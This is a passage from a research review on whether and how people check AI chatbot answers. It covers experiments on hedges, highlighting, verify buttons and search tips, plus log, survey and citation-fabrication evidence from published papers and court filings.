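More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. The descriptions helped them detect errors and decide when to rely on the system in three kinds of task. A similar notice for a chatbot might tell users to open the source for any research finding. But no study in the review compared riskier kinds of content with safer ones, so it isn't clear which kinds the notice should name.

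### Hedged answers

An assistant can also show doubt about a particular answer through its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues had people decide whether to rely on a model's answers to trivia questions or look them up themselves. Participants relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% beginning "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 decisions for each phrase. With so few decisions, small differences between phrases mean little, but chance can't explain the difference between 4% and 96%.

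In 2024, Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and two co-authors tested hedging in AI answers that people were free to check. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most of them saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems").

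| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Average time per question | 1.57 min | 2.13 min | 2.10 min | 2.03 min |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and people took no longer. A further analysis suggested that accuracy rose mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People without AI did about as well as the best AI group and finished sooner, though an assistant that was wrong less often would have been more useful.

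The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked as reminders to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google".

Hedges should be more useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Steyvers and colleagues, who matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was. But a model can be confident and wrong, and users may then be less careful than usual. Another participant in the hedging experiment assumed the AI was mostly right whenever it seemed confident.

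### Highlighted passages

Highlighting can show users which part of an answer to check. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes two experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues on choosing a car. In the first, 90 people compared pairs of SUVs using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI tool cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. People chose equally well with both tools until the last pair. On that pair, the AI tool tended to confuse a Toyota's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down, and only 47% of the people using it chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

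In the second experiment, all 120 people used an AI tool. For some, it highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the more probable numbers in green. On the pair where the tool tended to be wrong, 53% chose correctly with red highlights and 58% with both colours, compared with 26% of those who saw no highlights. Most people with highlights ran at least one more query, while most without them decided after the first.

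This was close to a best case for highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues set up the tool so that its errors appeared with low confidence and it had the correct measurements if people asked again. An ordinary assistant may give an invented figure with high confidence and repeat it when asked again. Even with the highlights, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

The experiment didn't test highlighting that missed an error. In that case, readers may assume the unmarked sentence is correct. The hedging experiment gives a slight hint of this. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the *unhedged* answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw hedges, though the difference may be due to chance.

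Software does miss some errors. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of error detectors, one detector based on GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 75% of the passages that human annotators had labelled as errors. Another model later analysed the missed passages and attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the annotators. If that is right, the detector missed about 11% of the real errors. The most common type of real error it missed was overgeneralisation, which resembles Illingworth's overclaims and is also hard for people to spot.

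Software also flags many correct statements. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a checker that compared AI statements with passages from heart disease guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of its flags identified real errors. Two independent versions of the checker agreed only moderately.

Even so, such marks could save a lot of work. If half of the flagged claims are wrong, and each check takes two minutes and always works, the user finds an error about every four minutes. In the earlier example, a person who checked whatever seemed suspicious needed nearly 12 minutes to find each error. But the software leaves some errors unmarked, so users should still check unmarked claims when a mistake would be serious.

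The software can also use the problems it flags to correct an answer before anyone reads it, so false alarms take some computing time instead of trying the user's patience. The cardiology system started with 284 real errors, and after correction 32 of its answers (1.7%) still contained one.

### Verify buttons

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar compared four interface designs in an experiment with 477 people. The first showed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The second had an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, and the third required people to press such a button before they could continue. The fourth had no warning or button.

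*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), written for Penn State, describes the procedure. The researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list, received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy, and then rated how credible the assistant was. Nearly half of those with the optional button pressed it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the warning icon alone did not lower it.

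As in Ding and colleagues' citation experiment, people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click. Suppose 50 people rate a false answer 6 out of 7 for credibility, and another 50 rate it 4. If only those who gave it a 4 click the button, and it doesn't change their ratings, the average will be 4 among those who clicked and 6 among those who didn't. The average for all 100 people will be 5, just as it would be without a button.

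McVerry reports the drop in trust for everyone who clicked the button, combining people who had to click with people who chose to. The drop may therefore partly reflect who chose to click. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. The group with the required button is especially useful because everyone in it had to click. If they trusted the assistant less than the group with no button did, the button must have caused the difference.

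Everybody in the experiment received a false answer, so lower trust was always the right response. With correct answers, the button might reassure people or make them suspicious for no reason. Pressing it once in a test of a new product also doesn't show how many people would press it on their hundredth question. And if the check behind the button raised as many false alarms as the cardiology checker, it would lead people to reject many correct statements.

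### Making people think first

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make users do part of the thinking before they can accept an answer. They may delay the AI's advice, ask for the user's own answer first, or give hints instead of a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs with AI suggestions about nutrition, some of them wrong, and found that the designs can reduce overreliance.

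An assistant can also ask questions instead of only making statements. In *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense* (MIT Technology Review), Heikkilä describes research suggesting that this could help people think more critically about what a chatbot tells them. A question may well expose a gap in an argument, but users still have to look for the source to catch an invented figure.

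*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made half of the advice wrong. One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", a third saw it with red and pink highlights on words the model had generated with low confidence, and a fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

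The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows how many times in 100 such cases people would reject right advice or follow wrong advice, assuming the AI is right 90 times.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Bad decisions per 100 if the AI is right 90 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 36 |
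| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 31 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 47 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 42 |

Highlighting and unstated answers were best at stopping people from following wrong advice. But people in those groups also seemed to reject more right advice, which would outweigh the benefit if the assistant were accurate. The differences for right advice were not statistically significant, so the last column is only a rough guide. The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

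The disclaimer's success did not carry over to the experiment's other task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, where none of the designs significantly improved the balance. Making people do the last step of the AI's calculation themselves reduced the share who moved towards its advice at all from 91% to 67% when the advice was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it wasn't. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think the advice was worth doing the arithmetic for.

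Highlighting may have worked better for the car buyers because it marked the numbers they needed and they could run another query. In the logic questions, it marked any word to which the model had assigned a low probability, whether or not the word was a mistake. Bo and colleagues also asked people not to consult other sources, so their experiment shows how the designs affect whether people accept advice, but not whether the designs lead people to check it.

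People were also poor at judging their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they followed wrong advice or ignored right advice than when they made the right choice. So designers can't assume that a user who feels surer after a warning has judged the answer well.

### Search tips on the results page

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Seek and You Shall Find*, tested a sidebar that guides people as they search, using nudges, which change the setting so that people act differently, and boosts, which teach skills they can use elsewhere. The sidebar first suggests looking up unfamiliar terms. After the first query, it offers better ones, for example with "systematic review" added. If the user opens no results within 20 seconds, it explains why reading the pages matters. When the user returns from the first page they open, it recommends comparing sources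 and warns about confirmation bias.

The researchers gave each of 170 people one medical question, such as whether probiotics help treat eczema, and either ordinary search results or results with the sidebar.

| | Ordinary results | With the sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of queries | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| Average number of results opened | 1.30 | 2.64 |
| Correct answers | 73.2% | 73.0% |

People searched much more with the sidebar but were no more accurate overall. They did slightly better on harder questions and slightly worse on the easiest ones, which nearly everyone got right without help. Bink and colleagues suggest that the extra searching may have made some people second-guess a correct answer. With 170 people spread over six questions, these differences could also be due to chance.

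The search tips that Elsweiler and colleagues tested had done much less to get people to search more. The sidebar's tips appeared when people could use them, and people could run a suggested query with one click. Of the 43 people who expanded the tip about better queries, 17 used at least one suggestion. Several others added similar terms to their own queries, which suggests they had learned from the tip. The team's earlier chat-based helper had required more effort and made searching more mentally demanding.

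The experiment used web searches, not AI answers. A similar sidebar next to an assistant's answer could suggest a query that leaves out the assistant's conclusion, or point to the number that most needs a source. The accuracy results are a reason to measure the errors people catch with such a tool, as well as the pages they open.

### Lower ratings and fading attention

Designs that make people more careful can also make a product less popular. Bo and colleagues found that all three designs made people rate the advice as less helpful. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and left people less confident. In Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to rely on the system in future, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. The car buyers, by contrast, rated the tool about equally with and without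 highlights.

Lower ratings can be warranted, since people should think less of an assistant that is often wrong. But companies have a commercial reason to avoid features that make their product seem worse. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that marketing can undo the company's warnings by presenting the assistant as reliable or already vetted.

Some of these designs also take users more time. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer added little, but their highlighting took people significantly longer to process. On the jar task, relative to the time taken on their first estimate, people who had to work out the answer themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who were simply shown it.

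Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Bo and colleagues refer to research on alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If an assistant is usually right, a notice under every answer will usually be unfounded. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording, or showing the notice only when errors are especially likely. The second idea fits the evidence on specific warnings, but it depends on software that can predict when errors are likely.

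None of the experiments with detailed results above shows that a design builds a habit, because none tested users after the design was removed. The tests of warnings, hedges, car highlights, verify buttons, disclaimers and search tips each took place in a single session. Bink and colleagues note that the effects of nudges tend to fade once the nudge is gone, while boosts could last longer because people learn a skill, but they did not test this with their own sidebar.

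To test whether a verify button or sidebar teaches people to check for themselves, a trial could give it to some people for two or three months, then remove it and compare how often they open sources with how often people who never had it do. Those who had learned only to rely on the tool might check less than the others once it was gone.

A permanent feature doesn't need to teach a lasting skill as long as people keep using it. It could also help them form a habit, because a button that always appears in the same place is a more consistent cue than a vague intention to be careful. But the habit might depend on that product.

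### What current assistants offer

The most common features are also the simplest. ChatGPT has long shown a notice that it can make mistakes, and Bo and colleagues based their disclaimer on such notices. Major assistants also search the web and link to sources, and some show short extracts from them. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) proposes a way to test whether the sources are credible and support the answers. There is better evidence for links and extracts than for a general notice, because they give users something to check.

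How a model hedges depends on how companies train and instruct it. Microsoft advises designers to use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", citing the 2024 hedging experiment. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with real users. Users can ask for hedges in an assistant's custom instructions, but these will help only as far as the model can detect when its answers are unreliable.

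Highlighting based on a model's word probabilities is harder for users to get. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 for their second experiment because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5. Bo and colleagues later recorded them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface. Blanchard and colleagues think organisations are unlikely to voluntarily add such highlighting, or notices that no source data exist. Sundar told McVerry that he hopes the research will persuade AI companies to build more verification tools.

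## What logs, surveys and public records show about everyday checking

Participants in most of these experiments knew they were expected to judge an answer. At home or at work, people check only if they think of it themselves. Logs of what people click and type show some of this everyday checking, and surveys show what people say about it. Published papers and court filings that contain invented sources show cases where checks failed or never took place.

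### Clicks on cited sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that the 900 American adults in the browsing study mentioned earlier made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* reports that the gap in ordinary clicks remained after accounting for the length and form of the query and for differences between people.

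The 1% figure is approximate. Pew counted a click if the next address a person visited matched one of the first three sources in the Overview, and most Overviews had at least three. Pew collected the Overviews by repeating the searches in April, and some of the sources may have changed by then. On a phone, Google may also hide the sources until the user taps "Show more". Even with these problems, the true rate of clicking is unlikely to be high.

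People click much more in experiments. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people given links to sources opened at least one for about a quarter of the answers. McVerry reports that nearly half of the people given an optional verify button pressed it. The questions in these experiments were harder or more serious than many Google searches, which are often for things like a shop's address that are rarely worth checking.

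Even so, users who click this rarely would catch very few errors. In the 2026 audit of trending searches, about 58% of Overviews, or 580 in every 1,000, contained at least one claim that their sources didn't support. If people click on these as rarely as Pew found for Overviews in general, they would open a cited source for about six of those 580.

Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed 258,935 queries made between February and August 2025 to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of Asta's two tools writes a report with citations, and clicking a citation opens an extract from the paper and a link to the paper's page. Users followed at least one such link in 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality.

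So people clicked less on the reports that probably needed more checking. Many of the clicks may not have been checks, since a good report gives people more reason to read the papers it cites. Haddad and colleagues use these clicks as a sign that a report was useful.

Clicks on the extracts were 27% more common on users' fourth queries than on first queries. Haddad and colleagues interpret this as people discovering that they can verify claims this way. If people who rarely check also gave up on Asta sooner, their leaving would explain part of the increase. The increase is still a hopeful sign, because an extract can be enough to check whether a source supports a claim.

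### Questions and objections in conversations

People can also question an answer in the chat itself. Biswas and Lin studied this in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), using two collections of conversations. ShareChat contains conversations people shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let researchers use them, and the study used those up to July 2025.

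A language model sorted 489,283 user replies by how they responded to the assistant's previous answer. Of these, 368,644 responded to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels in a sample of such replies, but did not measure how many the model had missed.

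This doesn't mean that people check more than a quarter of AI answers. The figure leaves out everyone who read an answer and left without replying. It counts "Are you sure?" as a check, although an assistant's response to that question is weak evidence about a factual claim. It also counts objections, some of which may only have been complaints that a suggested repair hadn't worked.

In many of these conversations, users may have had no link to open. About 32% of the assistants' answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because in a small sample of these apparent mentions, only about two-thirds really referred to an authority. The saved conversations may also lack some links that users saw. Even so, the assistants appear to have mentioned authorities far more often than they provided links.

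Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. Biswas and Lin studied 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies, and in the most sceptical tenth of these, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Because the study compared conversations, it could not show whether the same people were always sceptical. Yazan and colleagues found a similar divide between people, most of whom opened other websites either for every question or for none.

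Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. The behaviours included checking facts, asking Claude to explain its reasoning and pointing out missing context. All the conversations had several exchanges, so the sample excluded quick questions with a single answer.

In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced something such as a document, code or an app. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to explain their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to visibly check facts and 3.1 points less likely to visibly question Claude's reasoning.

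A document that looks finished may seem to need less checking. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some tasks, such as designing a screen for an app. It adds that people may test the app or show the document to a colleague later, and a record of the conversation would not include those checks.

### What people say about their checking

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites two larger surveys from 2025, both involving big accounting and consulting firms. In the EY AI Sentiment Index, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified AI output (27% in Germany). In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much.

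EY and KPMG advise companies on using AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their surveys also measure different things, so their apparent agreement that about a third of people check and two-thirds don't may be a coincidence. EY's figure covers regular checking, while someone who checks nine answers out of ten could reasonably tell KPMG that they rely on unchecked output.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* also reports its own online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, from December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the questions let people answer in their own words. Among those who used AI, 38% said they always verified its output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, which may have attracted people particularly interested in the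 subject.

Several people said they always verified AI output but also admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. They may have been sincere, since someone who looks up every fact in an essay may not think to check a summary, even though a summary can contain an invented finding such as the 27% memory gain.

The survey may also have changed how people felt about AI. It showed them a fabrication, and one person wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. People who have just seen one may be reluctant to admit that they never check.

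People who worry about AI errors may still use AI to look up facts. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci surveyed 776 people in February 2025 for *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025). Those who used AI for learning generally agreed that misinformation was a problem and that they needed to check facts, yet looking up facts was among their most frequent uses of AI.

Younger users may check less. Terzimehić and colleagues cite a survey of 395 students by Sublime and Renna, in which only 20% of students aged 13 to 16 revised what the AI had written, compared with up to 50% of older students. Revising a text can mean improving its style, so the share who looked for factual errors may have been lower.

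### Why surveys and logs disagree

The gap between the 38% who say they always verify and the 1% of visits on which people clicked a source doesn't show that people are lying, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. If everyone checked one answer in 50, a perfect log would show a checking rate of 2%, and everyone could truthfully say that they checked selectively.

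Logs and surveys also make different mistakes.

| Evidence | Checks it can miss | What it can wrongly count as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center's browsing data | A search on a device without tracking; a second Google search to test the answer; a comparison with what the person already knows | A click to read more or to buy something |
| Haddad and colleagues' click logs | Reading an extract without following its link, if only link clicks count; finding the paper through another search engine | A click to read or save a useful paper |
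| Biswas and Lin's conversations | Anything outside the chat | "Are you sure?"; a complaint about something other than accuracy |
| Surveys | Quick checks that people forget | An intention to check; a flattering answer; a glance at the answer to see whether it seems plausible |

Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how much checking the 1% might miss. Even if every click on an ordinary search result was a check, people checked by clicking something on the page on only about 9% of visits with an Overview. Some of those who searched again may also have been checking. But on 26% of visits with an Overview, the person closed the browser for at least five seconds, so the main ways they could still have checked were searching on another device or relying on memory.

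Other research also gives reason to doubt people's own accounts. For example, the civics students in Brodsky and colleagues' trial reported much more lateral reading than they showed in the test. Logs are therefore probably a better guide than surveys to how often people check routine answers, though surveys are more useful for learning how people decide.

Even a complete log of clicks would not show whether users' checks caught fabrications. In Ouyang and Narechania's study, participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and their satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. People who are satisfied with a wrong answer have no reason to report it or change their habits.

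### Invented references in published papers

Researchers are responsible for the references in their papers, and moderators, reviewers and editors may look at them too, so an invented reference in a published paper has got past all of them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for invented references among the 111 million in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which collects published medical and biological articles.

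Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference's title in two scholarly databases and then, if necessary, on Google Scholar. A few real references always fail this kind of search, because of formatting errors or because the databases don't include the work. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose. They used the earlier share as a baseline and counted only the rise above it as invented references, so they can estimate the number of invented references without deciding whether any particular one is fake.

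By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend continued through December.

Many papers contained a small share of invented references among real ones, so a few authors with largely fake bibliographies could not account for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think authors probably asked an AI for references, received a mixture of real and invented ones, and used some without checking each one.

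Later readers caught few of these errors. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers containing suspect references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of those references remained.

Looking up the title would have exposed most of these references, so their survival shows that even people with a duty to check often skip this easy step. But title searches are becoming less reliable. Google Scholar can list a work solely because other papers cite it, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Opening the paper itself is therefore a safer check than finding its title there.

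The estimate covers only invented titles. Zhao and colleagues believe that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common and harder to detect. This fits Illingworth's experience of seeing overclaims more often than fake references.

These figures don't reveal how often authors fail to check. The share of invented references in print depends on three things:

share in print = a × h × m

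Here a is the share of references that come from an AI, h is the share of AI-supplied references that are invented, and m is the share of invented references that authors miss. Suppose h is 20%, near the bottom of the range in the experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite. If AI supplied 20% of the references in arXiv papers, authors would need to miss only about 10% of the invented ones to produce the observed 0.39%. If AI supplied 2%, they would need to miss about 98%. The observed rate could therefore come from fairly careful authors who use AI a lot or from careless ones who use it a little.

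The much higher rates in the GhostCite test come from models working alone, with no author to remove the bad references.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have an even more obvious reason to check, because a judge may punish them for citing a case that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin mention, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in June 2023 after they submitted fictitious court decisions that an AI system had generated. Zhao and colleagues cite a more recent example, an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which a top law firm acknowledged that AI hallucinations had created errors in a court filing.

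Such cases show that professional duty and the threat of punishment don't guarantee that lawyers will check even whether a cited case exists. But counting them can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because the count leaves out invented cases that lawyers catch and delete before filing, as well as those that nobody notices afterward. To work out a rate, researchers would also need to know how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI.

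A rising count would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Lawyers might be checking less, but they might also be using AI more, or judges and opposing lawyers might be looking up more citations. Fabrications in private use are much less likely to be discovered, because someone who asks an assistant about a diet, unlike a party to a lawsuit, has no opponent with a strong incentive to find mistakes.

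### What predicts checking

A quarter of participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they checked more when the stakes were higher. Several checked information for university or work but not simple facts or things that didn't matter to them. This fits the earlier comparison of the effort and benefits of checking, but the lawyers and researchers also had a lot to lose, so high stakes alone don't ensure that people check.

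Trust in the assistant seems to make people check less. One participant who didn't verify answers explained, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable". Encountering errors doesn't always reduce this trust. About two-thirds of the AI users in the survey had encountered fabrications, yet about half of all users said their trust was unchanged. People may also have noticed mainly the obvious errors, since more than half of those who had encountered fabrications said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content.

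People who know a subject can recognise a false claim more easily, but they can also feel sure enough not to look anything up. Records of published papers suggest that experience helps. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained invented references had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers. Less experienced researchers may find it harder to spot a reference that doesn't exist, but they may also use AI more. Invented references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer people had read the reference list.

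Users' scepticism also varies with the kind of output. Biswas and Lin found that 14.0% of technical help conversations fell into the most sceptical tenth, compared with 12.4% of those seeking information and only 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users notice when a repair fails or a program crashes, but can easily miss a false sentence in a fluent paragraph. This fits Anthropic's finding that people check facts less when Claude produces a finished piece of work.

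The wording of an answer had little connection with whether people questioned it. Users asked for evidence slightly more often when an answer expressed uncertainty, but the measured features of an answer, such as hedges and links, predicted the user's reply only a little better than chance. The subject of the conversation and how far it had progressed were somewhat better predictors, but still weak.

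There is less evidence about time pressure. The *Calibrated Trust* study suggests it as one reason people who say they always check sometimes don't, but does not measure it. Zhao and colleagues found that authors whose papers contained invented references had increased their output much faster than comparable authors since 2022. They may have been working in a hurry, or just using AI to write more papers.

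Many people also have no regular time for using AI that they could attach a checking habit to. In Terzimehić and colleagues' survey, about half of those who used AI for learning had no particular time of day for it, and nearly 70% had no particular day of the week.
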